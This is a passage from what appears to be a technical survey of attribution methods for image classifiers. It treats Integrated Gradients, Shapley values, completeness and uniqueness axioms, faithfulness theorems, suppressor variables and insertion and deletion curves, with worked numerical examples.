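One remedy is to average the scores for a black and a white baseline, which gives 0.5 here. Another is to average over baselines drawn from the training images, because all-black and all-white images are unlike anything in the training data. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, show that such averaged scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines, which is a modified form of completeness. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*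 (2026) replaces the path of images with a path of probability distributions, along which information about the pixels gradually increases. The scores then add up to the change in the network's average output along the path. The user still has to choose a starting distribution that contains little information about the pixels.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the attribution scores divide up the output itself and one can ignore the baseline. This makes sense for probabilities, which are the outputs in their definition, but less sense for class scores. Adding 100 to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a class score of zero has no special meaning.

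### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among the players. For images, let v(S) be the class score when the pixels in a set S have their values from the image and all others have their baseline values. Starting from the baseline, switch on the pixels one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change it causes. The Shapley value of a pixel is its average credit over all n! orders:

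φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of pixels that exclude pixel i, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the pixels in which exactly those in S come before i.

Shapley values satisfy completeness because, whatever order the pixels are switched on in, the changes in output add up to the total change from the baseline to the image, and so do their averages over all orders. For max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 0.5) with a black baseline, switching on x₁ first gives the credits (−1, 0), and switching on x₂ first gives (−0.5, −0.5). The Shapley values are therefore (−0.75, −0.25). Integrated Gradients gives (−0.67, −0.33), and both maps add up to −1, the total change in output.

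This proof needs no gradients, so it applies to any classifier. It also shows that the credits from a single random order add up exactly, so a correct total is no evidence that an approximation based on a few sampled orders is close to the true Shapley values.

### What completeness guarantees

Completeness puts the scores in the same unit as the class score, so a score of 2 accounts for 2 points of the change in the class score. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, such as an estimated insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label. Completeness also rules out a blank map when the output has changed, which gradient × input produces in the one-pixel example.

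Completeness does not determine which pixels get the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues state that if the image and the baseline differ in one pixel and have different outputs, completeness ensures that this pixel gets a nonzero score. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a complete method could credit an unchanged pixel instead. Integrated Gradients avoids crediting unchanged pixels only because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for them.

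The completeness proof for Integrated Gradients also holds for curved paths, and each choice of path gives a different complete method. Lerma and Lucas use the product x₁x₂ to show how much the resulting scores can vary. For a rising path from the black image (0, 0) to the white image (1, 1), the first pixel's score is the area below the path within the unit square, and the second pixel's score is the area above it. The scores always add up to 1, but the split can be anything from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Choosing between these maps requires further axioms. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even complete and linear methods can fail when used to answer basic questions about a model.

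### Uniqueness theorems and their repair

Four axioms uniquely determine the Shapley value: completeness, the dummy property, linearity and symmetry, which requires equal scores for pixels with interchangeable roles. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a short proof. It starts with a function v that is 1 when all pixels in some set T are on and 0 otherwise. The pixels outside T have no effect, so they score zero. Those in T are interchangeable, so they share the total of 1 equally. Every other v is a weighted sum of such functions in exactly one way, so linearity determines its scores.

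A popular variant of the theorem omits symmetry. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, derives the Shapley value from completeness, a zero score for missing features, and *consistency*. Consistency means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every combination of features. These conditions are too weak to single out the Shapley value, because adding pixels in one fixed order and crediting each with the resulting change in output also meets them. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) includes a symmetry condition and proves that the Shapley value is the only solution.

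The theorem also assumes that the scores depend only on v, which covers only images where each pixel has either its original or its baseline value. Integrated Gradients also uses the brightness levels in between. For x₁³x₂ with both pixels white and a black baseline, the Shapley value is (½, ½) and Integrated Gradients gives (¾, ¼). Removing either pixel lowers the output from 1 to 0, which supports the equal split, although Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call such a split naive in a similar example. Dimming the first pixel slightly lowers the output three times as much as dimming the second, which supports the Integrated Gradients split.

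Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps that Integrated Gradients is unique. They first claimed that path methods are the only ones with completeness, linearity, the dummy property and implementation invariance, based on a theorem about dividing the cost of a project among its participants. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem doesn't apply to neural networks. In the cost problem, greater demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share, but in a classifier, making a pixel brighter can lower a class score, and the pixel can get a negative attribution.

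This difference allows paths that double back. For x₁x₂, suppose the path goes from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (1, 1), back through (0, 1) to (0, 0), then through (1, 0) to (1, 1) again. The resulting scores are (−1, 2). The method meets all four axioms but gives the first pixel a negative score, even though brightening either pixel never lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the same gap invalidates two later uniqueness claims, including one in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019).

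The second step was the claim that the straight path is the only one that respects symmetry. Lerma and Lucas disprove this with a path that is straight when two pixels have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, and curved otherwise. Symmetry constrains only the first case. They consider their path artificial and see no reason to use it in practice.

Lundstrom and colleagues fix the first step with an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*. If the output never falls as pixels move from their baseline values towards their image values, no pixel may get a negative score. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy property are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never move a pixel back towards its baseline value. The proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the model non-decreasing, applies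 the cost-sharing theorem and subtracts the linear function's scores, which are already known. The result extends to ReLU networks if the paths don't run along kinks.

These averages include both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, so singling out one of them takes more axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove several theorems that single out Integrated Gradients. One uses *affine scale invariance*, which requires the scores to stay the same when an input's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. All paths must then be stretched copies of a single path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1), and symmetry forces that path to be straight.

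| Axioms | What they leave |
|---|---|
| Completeness, dummy, linearity, symmetry; scores depend only on v | Shapley value |
| Completeness, dummy, linearity, non-decreasing positivity | Averages of paths that never double back |
| A single path that never doubles back, symmetry, affine scale invariance | Integrated Gradients |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Integrated Gradients |

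Proportionality requires each pixel's score to be proportional to its brightness when the output depends only on the sum of the pixels and the baseline is black. For max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 0.5), Integrated Gradients gives (0.33, 0.17), while the Shapley value gives both pixels 0.25 because neither pixel alone produces a positive output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that proportionality seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best. The repaired theorems are correct, but they justify Integrated Gradients only to someone who already wants the extra axioms.

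### How close complete scores are to the gradient

Taimeskhanov and Garreau approach the axioms from the other direction and ask how far apart the methods that satisfy them can be. Near any image x₀, a smooth function is a constant, plus a linear function with the slopes at x₀, plus a remainder R for its curvature. Linearity allows a method to score these parts separately. The constant scores zero, and the linear part has only one possible map, as with every additive model. For any complete and linear method with the dummy property, therefore,

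φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R)

where ∇f is the gradient and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. With x₀ = x and a black baseline, the first term is gradient × input.

To bound the second term, they assume that a small change in the model changes the map only a little. Formally, if the outputs of two models never differ by more than δ, their maps differ by at most L · δ. Let M be the largest curvature of f, measured by the norm of its matrix of second derivatives, and let d be the number of input values, each between 0 and 1. No two images are further apart than √d, so the remainder is at most M · d/2 and its map has a length of at most

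L · d · M / 2

A linear model has no curvature, so M is zero and only the gradient term is left.

The bound is weak in high dimensions. L is at least 2, as shown by a one-pixel function that equals 1 at the image, −1 at the baseline and never leaves this range. Its size is at most 1, but completeness and the dummy property give the pixel a score of 2. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 input values, so the bound is at least 150,528 · M. Guaranteeing a remainder below 1 would require M to be less than seven millionths. The bound is informative only for models that become almost flat as the number of pixels grows.

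Integrated Gradients doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. One counterexample is the model ε · sin((x₁ − x₂)/ε) at (1, 1) with a black baseline. Its output never exceeds ε in size, but its gradient is (1, −1) all along the path, so the scores are also (1, −1). As ε shrinks, the model approaches zero while the scores stay the same, so no finite L exists. The remainder for Integrated Gradients can still be bounded directly. The gradient at γ(t) differs from the gradient at the image by at most M(1 − t)√d, and averaging over the path gives a bound of M√d/2, or about 194 · M for the same image size. The Shapley value does meet the conditions, with an L of at most 2√d.

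Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending the theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing their kinks. They think this may show that every method that satisfies the axioms shares the known problems of gradient × input, such as its resemblance to an edge detector. But the more closely a smoothed network follows the original, the more sharply it bends at the kinks, so M and the bound grow without limit. For 1 − relu(1 − x), any slight smoothing that leaves the function flat at x = 2 keeps gradient × input at 0 and Integrated Gradients at 1 there.

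### Completeness versus weak dependence

Within a linear region, a ReLU network has the same gradient for every image. Srinivas and Fleuret's *weak dependence* requires the same of attribution maps, which may depend on which region an image is in but not on where it lies within that region. This conflicts with completeness in the usual sense because the class score generally varies within a region, while the pixel scores, and therefore their sum, stay the same.

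Srinivas and Fleuret prove a stronger result with a looser definition of completeness, under which a map is complete if some formula recovers the output f(x) from the map and the image together. Scores that add up to the output satisfy this definition, but so does the plain gradient of a ReLU network without biases, because gradient × input then adds up to f(x). Even this looser requirement is incompatible with weak dependence for piecewise linear models in general. Each linear region has its own weights and constant, and a map that is fixed within the region has too few scores to encode both, just as with a single linear model.

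They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. The three images in the table lie in the second region, and the baseline is (0, 0).

| Image | Output | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

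The path to each image crosses the first region, where the gradient is (1, 3), before it enters the second. At (4, 4), the first pixel scores 1 · 1 + 3 · 3 = 10 and the second scores 3 · 1 + 1 · 3 = 6. At (1.5, 1.5), only a third of the path is in the second region, so the second pixel scores higher. Srinivas and Fleuret call this ranking counter-intuitive because the output is three times as sensitive to the first pixel at all three images.

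The ranking nevertheless orders the pixels correctly by contribution. Their function is zero when only one input exceeds 1, so it has jumps and no ReLU network can compute it. But the continuous function x₁ + 3x₂ + 2relu(x₁ − 1) − 2relu(x₂ − 1) agrees with it in both regions and has the same scores. This function is additive, so these are the only scores that satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy property. Each score also equals the drop in output when its pixel is set to zero, which at (1.5, 1.5) is 2.5 for the first pixel and 3.5 for the second.

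### Full gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret respond to the impossibility by giving up the restriction to pixels. If one doubles all the pixel values and all the biases of a ReLU network, its output doubles as well. A function with this property equals the sum of its inputs times their slopes, so

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ

where the second sum runs over all the biases in the network. The *full gradient* consists of the pixel slopes and the bias terms bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ. It is constant within each linear region, and together with the image it recovers the output exactly. It also needs no baseline. For 1 − relu(1 − x) at x = 2, the pixel and the inner bias get 0, and the outer constant gets the whole output of 1.

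The drawback is that part of the explanation no longer refers to pixels. In this example, the full gradient attributes nothing to the only pixel, even though changing it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The bias terms also depend on how the network is built. For non-negative x, relu(x) − relu(x − 1) computes the same function, but its full gradient assigns the credit of 1 to the bias of a hidden unit. Normalisation layers also add implicit biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that these are often much larger than the constants listed in the network's code.

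FullGrad is an approximation for drawing heatmaps. In a convolutional layer, the bias terms form a grid that corresponds to locations in the image. FullGrad takes their absolute values, rescales them, stretches each grid to the size of the image and adds the results to a similarly processed gradient × input map. It leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, which don't correspond to locations in the image. The result is again one number per pixel, so the impossibility theorem applies to it. Its scores also no longer add up to the output, because of the absolute values and rescaling.

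## Faithfulness: what a pixel's score says about the model

Completeness concerns the sum of all the scores in a map, but a viewer usually wants to interpret a particular pixel's score. People read a high score in at least three ways. It may mean that changing the pixel slightly would change the class score (a *local effect*). It may mean that replacing the pixel with its baseline value would change the class score (a *removal effect*). Or it may mean that the pixel carries *class information*, so knowing its brightness would let someone guess the class better than chance.

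A pixel can have one of these properties without the others. In the one-pixel network 1 − relu(1 − x), the pixel has a removal effect of 1 at x = 2 but no local effect, because the output is flat there. A watermark that appears only on photographs of horses carries class information even if the classifier ignores it, in which case its pixels have neither effect.

For additive models, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give each pixel a score that equals the drop in output when that pixel is removed, meaning set to its baseline value. When pixels interact, a pixel can score zero even though removing it changes the output. For example, the function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 if exactly one of two pixels is white, and 0 if both are white or both are black. For the all-white image and a black baseline, both methods give each pixel a score of 0, although removing either pixel alone raises the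 output from 0 to 1.

### Defining faithfulness to local effects

*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) formally defines the local reading. A method is *locally qualitatively faithful* if slightly brightening a pixel with a positive score raises the probability of the class and slightly darkening it lowers that probability, with the opposite effects for a pixel with a negative score. *Quantitative* faithfulness also requires the changes in output to be proportional to the scores.

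These definitions favour the gradient. A qualitatively faithful method never gives a pixel a score opposite in sign to its slope. Potyka and colleagues also prove that a quantitatively faithful method either matches the gradient or relies on a worse approximation of the classifier. They recommend the gradient whenever the classifier is differentiable and its inputs are continuous.

The qualitative definition restricts only nonzero scores, so a map of zeros satisfies it. Potyka and colleagues offer a stronger version, which also requires the output to stay constant when a pixel with a score of zero changes slightly. No method can satisfy this version for every model. For example, if a model outputs (x − ½)² for a pixel of brightness x, the output rises from x = ½ whether the pixel gets brighter or darker, so a positive, negative or zero score would be wrong.

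### A zero score for a pixel with a steep slope

Complete methods can fail the local reading even on an image with a single pixel. If the pixel's brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is black, completeness requires its score to be f(0.8) − f(0).

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 0.9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| relu(5x − 2) + relu(2 − 5x) | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
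| 4 − relu(5x − 2) − relu(2 − 5x) | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| relu(5x − 2) | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 5x − 2 | −2 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 5x − 2 + 3relu(2 − 5x) | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | −2 |

The pixel has a score of 0 in three of these models. Brightening it to 0.9 leaves one model's output unchanged, raises another's and lowers the third's. Also knowing the class score would not help distinguish the models, since all six output 2 for the image.

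Models with identical local behaviour can also get different scores. Four of the models compute 5x − 2 whenever the brightness is above 0.4, but their scores are 0, 2, 4 and −2. The last score is negative even though that model's output rises as the pixel gets brighter.

All six scores in these examples correctly measure the effect of removing a pixel. The examples don't require a deep network or interaction between pixels. The problem arises even in additive models if the output is nonlinear somewhere between the baseline and the image. It doesn't affect linear models, where the score is w(x − x′), so dividing it by x − x′ gives the exact slope as long as the pixel differs from its baseline.

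### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the local reading is unreliable for every complete and linear method. Suppose a viewer wants to know how the class score depends on pixel j while its brightness stays within δ of its current value and the other pixels stay fixed. The viewer must choose between two descriptions of this dependence, g₀ and g₁. For example, g₀ could be constant and g₁ increasing.

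The viewer decides by a rule h, which takes the attribution map and returns the probability of choosing g₁. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- *Specificity* is the lowest probability of choosing g₀ among all models that really follow g₀ near the image.
- *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability of choosing g₁ among all models that really follow g₁ there.

A viewer who ignores the map and picks g₁ with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. The theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear method does better than this:

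specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

"Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the linearity property. It applies only to additive models, and requires each pixel's score to equal the score the pixel would get if its function gⱼ were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both satisfy this requirement.

One of the theorem's two assumptions is that the possible brightness values extend beyond the interval on both sides and the baseline has some probability of lying outside the interval. A single baseline must therefore differ from the image by more than δ in pixel j. Bilodeau and colleagues consider this assumption mild because a black baseline is usually far from the image. It fails for black pixels, however, which many photographs contain. The theorem's conclusion still holds for a pixel that matches the baseline exactly, because its score is zero in every additive model, whatever its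 local effect.

The other assumption is that the class of possible models contains the continuous functions that match g₀ or g₁ inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can compute these functions if g₀ and g₁ are also piecewise linear. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models because they can't compute such functions.

The proof constructs two models that differ near the image but have the same map. For any target score φ for pixel j, each model follows its own g₀ on the interval and then a straight line to the baseline, sloped so that the output at the baseline is φ less than the output at the image. The model ignores all other pixels, so every complete and linear method gives pixel j a score of φ and the others 0. For the pixel with a brightness of 0.8, if δ is 0.1 and the output rises with a slope of 5 and equals 2 at the image, then the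 output at 0.7 is 1.5. A straight line from there up to 2 at black makes the score 0.

The same construction works for g₁. Both models now have the same map, so the rule chooses g₁ with the same probability p for both. Its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity is at most p, so they add up to at most 1.

Because g₀ and g₁ are arbitrary, the theorem covers several practical uses of attribution. One is *recourse*, or deciding whether to increase or decrease a feature to raise the output. Another is checking whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark it should ignore. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a clinical-trial study that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival. The theorem requires features with more than a few possible values, so it would not cover on-off criteria. But the same inference fails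 for the function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ with on-off inputs, where both Shapley values are zero even though both inputs affect the output.

Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case values over a class of models, so a single model is enough to make a rule fail. The theorem doesn't show that the rule fails for most trained networks. Finding out how common such failures are requires either assumptions about which models occur or tests on real ones.

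### How often the sign is wrong

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate an average failure rate at the image x = 1 for the one-pixel models axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a follows a standard normal distribution. They average the score over a distribution of baselines in which the mean of xⁿ is between ½ and 1. They conclude that the score and the slope have opposite signs with a probability between ¼ and ½.

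The proof also assumes, without stating it, that the baselines average to zero. The score is then a(1 − m) − 1, where m is the mean of xⁿ, and it is positive only if a exceeds 1/(1 − m), which is at least 2. The slope na − 1 is positive if a exceeds 1/n, which is at most ½. The signs therefore differ whenever a is between ½ and 2, so they differ with a probability of at least 0.29. A single baseline at 0.8 violates the assumption. With n = 2, the mean of x² is then 0.64, which meets the stated condition, but the signs differ only about 2% of the time. The result holds for pixel values centred on zero, but not for baselines in general.

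They also tested trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three sets of small images: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. On each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and chose 20 test examples. They then changed one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. For images, each feature was a single pixel, and they tested only a sample of ten pixels.

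In one task, the team used the score to predict whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. In the other, they used the size of the score to predict whether the output varied unusually strongly. They made both predictions by comparing the score with a threshold, and tried 40 thresholds. The results form a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms. Random guessing gives a diagonal line.

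The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to the diagonal in almost all experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

Part of the failure on tabular data comes from the test of direction, which is based on the assumption that a high score means raising the feature raises the output. This assumption can fail even for a linear model if the feature's value is below its baseline. With a weight of 3, a value of 0.2 and a baseline of 0.5, the score is −0.9, although raising the feature raises the output. The team centred the tabular features on zero, so many values lay below the baseline of zeros. This mistake can't occur when each feature's minimum is the baseline, and Integrated Gradients generally did better with that baseline. Applied papers do interpret scores this way, as Bilodeau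 and colleagues point out, so the poor results are still a warning to practitioners.

The mistake cannot explain the results of Integrated Gradients on images, because no pixel is darker than a black baseline. The gradient's failure on images is more surprising, since the gradient measures local effects directly. Results were similar for changes between 1% and 50% of the range, but with smaller changes the output sometimes stayed the same within the computer's numerical precision. A single pixel may matter too little in these networks for a ranking by score to mean much. The SHAP results are also weak evidence about individual pixels, because the software hid pixels in groups to keep the computation feasible.

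### Gradients and direct queries

For tiny changes, the gradient does answer the viewer's question. Bilodeau and colleagues state that, for any ε, there is a δ at which a rule based on the slope can distinguish, with a specificity and sensitivity of 1, models whose output changes by at most δε/2 within the interval from those whose output changes by more than δε. However, δ depends on the model in their proof, while the statement requires one δ for the whole class. A ReLU network can have a kink arbitrarily close to the image, so no single δ works for all such networks. The claim does hold for a class of models that share a limit on how sharply they curve.

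For larger changes, one can run the model on altered images. Suppose that the output changes by at least ε somewhere in an interval of length δ above the pixel's present brightness, and that its slope never exceeds L. The output must then differ from its original value over a stretch at least ε/L long. A brightness chosen at random from the interval falls in this stretch with a probability of at least ε/(Lδ), and n independent choices all miss it with a probability of at most

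(1 − ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L = 1, the interval is 0.05 and the output changes by 0.01, running the model 11 times detects the effect with a probability above 90%. A pixel that has no effect never causes a false alarm. Integrated Gradients usually needs more computation, but it scores all the pixels at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a bound of this kind and extend it to groups of pixels, where the number of runs grows exponentially with group size. For ten pixels that vary together, such as those under a small watermark, they estimate about 20,000 runs. The guarantee also depends on knowing L, which is hard to bound tightly for a deep network.

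### Suppressor variables

Even in a linear model, a pixel's score doesn't always show whether the pixel contains information about the class. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. The signal s determines the class, and the disturbance d is unrelated to it. In a photograph, the first pixel could lie on an object and the second on the background, and d could be the light that falls on both. The model f = x₁ − x₂ equals s, so it is always right, but it uses x₂, which has no information about the class on its own.

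Let s and d each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other. With a black baseline, the four possible images have these scores:

| Class s | Light d | Image (x₁, x₂) | Output | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, −1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | (2, −1) |

The second pixel's score depends only on the light and is the same for both classes. Someone who saw only this pixel could guess the class correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. With only the first pixel, they could be correct 75% of the time, because a value of 1 could come from either class. With both pixels, they could always be correct. The second pixel is a *suppressor variable*, an input with no statistical relation to the class that the model uses to cancel noise in another input.

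The scores describe the model correctly. Setting the second pixel of (2, 1) to black raises the output from 1 to 2, which matches the pixel's score of −1. The map misleads only a viewer who concludes that the background contains evidence against the class.

Changing the scene also affects this model differently from editing the image file. Turning on the light changes the image from (1, 0) to (2, 1), and the output stays at 1. Brightening only the second pixel in the file changes (1, 0) to (1, 1), and the output falls to 0. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) states that intervening on the suppressor in a nearly identical example would not affect the model's output. This is true of changes in the scene, which alter both inputs, but false of edits to a single pixel.

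Suppressors are not limited to noise that cancels exactly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, consider two inputs with normally distributed noise, of which only the first contains the class signal. The noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights in the ratio

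w₁ : w₂ = 1 : −c · s₁/s₂

The uninformative input therefore gets some weight whenever the noise is correlated. If c = 0.8 and the first input is three times as noisy as the second, the uninformative input's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative input. Keeping only the highest scores in a map would not remove the uninformative input.

Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for several methods on this problem. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor nonzero scores. (Their formula for Integrated Gradients wrongly contains squared input values, but the conclusion holds unless the suppressor equals its baseline.) The methods that give the suppressor a score of exactly zero all use statistics of the training data. Methods that use only the model can't give suppressors zero in general, because the same weights can cancel noise in one dataset and combine two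 independent pieces of evidence in another.

### Was class information ever the aim?

Haufe and colleagues propose that attribution methods should satisfy the *statistical association property*, which requires any feature marked as important to be statistically related to the class on its own. They argue that most practical uses of attribution depend on this property. Without it, a doctor who sees irrelevant tissue highlighted may reject a classifier that uses the tissue only to correct for brightness. An auditor who sees a high score for gender in a hiring model may suspect discrimination when the model is removing the influence of gender from another input. A researcher looking for the causes of a disease may pursue a variable that has no connection with it.

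Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most existing attribution methods aim to explain the model by finding the features it uses, and that a developer who wants to discard unused inputs needs this information. In the two-pixel example, discarding the second pixel would reduce the best possible accuracy from 100% to 75%, so a method that gave that pixel a score of zero would mislead the developer.

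The term "false-positive attribution" is therefore too strong, because it suggests that a suppressor's score is an error. The objection does correctly limit what people may infer from the score. Proofs from completeness, the dummy property and linearity concern only the model, so they can't show that a pixel carries information about the class.

### Methods that discount suppressors

An early remedy, the Pattern method, scores each input of a linear model by its covariance with the model's output. In the example with the light, the output is s. Its covariance is 0.25 with the first pixel and 0 with the second, so the suppressor gets a score of 0.

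The method has the opposite weakness to gradient × input. If we add a third pixel that always equals s but that the model ignores, its covariance with the output is also 0.25. It therefore gets as much credit as the first pixel, which violates the dummy property. A watermark that occurs mainly in one class would get a high score from the Pattern method even if the classifier had learned to ignore it, and a developer could waste time correcting a shortcut that the model doesn't use.

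Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal. It fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the image being explained, for instance with LIME. It then collects training images, gives more weight to those that resemble that image, and computes how strongly each pixel varies with the linear model's output. The team uses this output instead of the true class labels because using the labels would explain the task rather than the model. But pixels that the classifier ignores can still get credit if they vary with the linear model's output.

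For a three-input example with one suppressor, Gjølbye and colleagues calculate that PatternLocal gives the suppressor a score of exactly zero. Their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but giving more weight to nearby images changes these covariances. In the earlier model x₁ − x₂, suppose s and d are normally distributed with a variance of 1. If the weights follow a bell curve of the same variance, the scores are proportional to (2, −1) instead of (1, 0). With a narrower curve they approach (1, −1), the model weights that the method was supposed to correct. The suppressor's zero score therefore holds only when the neighbourhood is so wide that the method is hardly local.

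On synthetic images in which the team knew which pixels determined the class, PatternLocal came closer to those pixels than the other attribution methods in the nonlinear tasks. In one task with correlated noise, edge filters that don't use the classifier did as well as PatternLocal or better. The team had tuned each method's settings using the known answers, which nobody has for real photographs. PatternLocal also needs training images that line up with one another, as medical scans do.

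*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) traces the problem to *collider bias*. A collider is a variable with two causes, such as the first pixel in the example, which depends on both the signal and the light. The two causes are unrelated across all images but related among images with the same collider value. For example, when the first pixel is 1, a dark second pixel implies class 1 and a bright one implies class 0.

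Their example is a blood test for diabetes in a patient who has eaten breakfast. Carbohydrates and diabetes both raise blood glucose. In Shapley values computed from such data, a large breakfast counts as evidence against diabetes, because it could also explain a high reading. This inference about the patient is valid, but it doesn't mean that eating more prevents diabetes.

Looking at each input separately avoids collider bias but misses inputs that are informative only in combination. If x₁ and x₂ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability and the target is x₁x₂, neither input alone gives any information about the target, although together they determine it. (Martin and Haufe print this example with the values 0 and 1, for which it doesn't work, since x₁ = 0 already implies that the product is 0.)

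An alternative, cc-Shapley, keeps the combinations but treats the other inputs as set by intervention rather than observed. Setting the glucose level by intervention would reveal nothing about its causes, so breakfast gets no credit. The method requires a diagram of which variables cause which. Such a diagram is plausible for a blood test, but nobody has one for the pixels of a photograph. cc-Shapley is also defined only in terms of the target and the inputs, so its exact scores describe the data rather than a particular trained network.

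### Watermarks on cats and dogs

*Feature salience* tests whether heatmaps of deep networks reflect class information in practice. The team trained networks on three versions of a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the images in each class had one. The third had none. The team then computed heatmaps for test images with and without the watermark, using Integrated Gradients, two LRP rules and two other methods.

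Only the networks trained on the first version could learn to use the watermark as a shortcut. They did use it, since their AUROC (an accuracy measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance to 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common in both classes. If the maps reflected class information, the watermark should have stood out far more in these networks' maps than in the others'.

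The watermark stood out in the maps in every case. Its presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the maps gave that area. Whether it had been related to the class in training explained at most 3%. The maps also gave the watermark much less importance when bright pixels had small values instead of large ones, as expected of methods that multiply by the pixel value.

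Despite these results, the maps may still have been right about the networks. A network trained with watermarks in both classes may use the watermarked area to cancel the mark's effect on the animal behind it. A network trained without watermarks may also react to them, and the AUROC of such networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had a watermark. But a developer looking for shortcuts needs to tell these cases apart, and a bright watermark in the heatmap looked much the same in all of them.

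## Testing faithfulness by removing pixels and by controlled ground truth

Testers can directly measure how removing pixels changes a trained network's output, but removing a single pixel from a photograph rarely changes it much. Most tests therefore remove many pixels, in order of their attribution scores.

### Insertion and deletion curves

A *deletion curve* plots the output for a class as the tester removes pixels from the image, highest-scoring first. An *insertion curve* plots the output as the tester adds pixels to the baseline in the same order. If the highest-scoring pixels matter most, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early. A good map therefore has a small area under its deletion curve and a large area under its insertion curve.

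For example, let f = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄, with four white pixels and a black baseline. The class score is 10, and the table gives the outputs as fractions of 10. The area is the average of the four values.

| Pixels added or removed | Insertion, correct order | Deletion, correct order | Insertion, reverse order | Deletion, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
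| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Area | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The curves depend only on how the map ranks the pixels, so the map (100, 3, 2, 1) gets the same areas as the correct map, (4, 3, 2, 1), although its first score is far too high. On real classifiers, researchers often plot the probability of the class. They commonly turn removed pixels black for the deletion curve but start the insertion curve from a blurred copy of the image, so the two curves have different baselines.

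Some papers start deletion with the lowest-scoring pixels instead, so a good map keeps the output high for as long as possible. With the same baseline, this gives the insertion curve in reverse.

### When one ranking is best for every number of pixels

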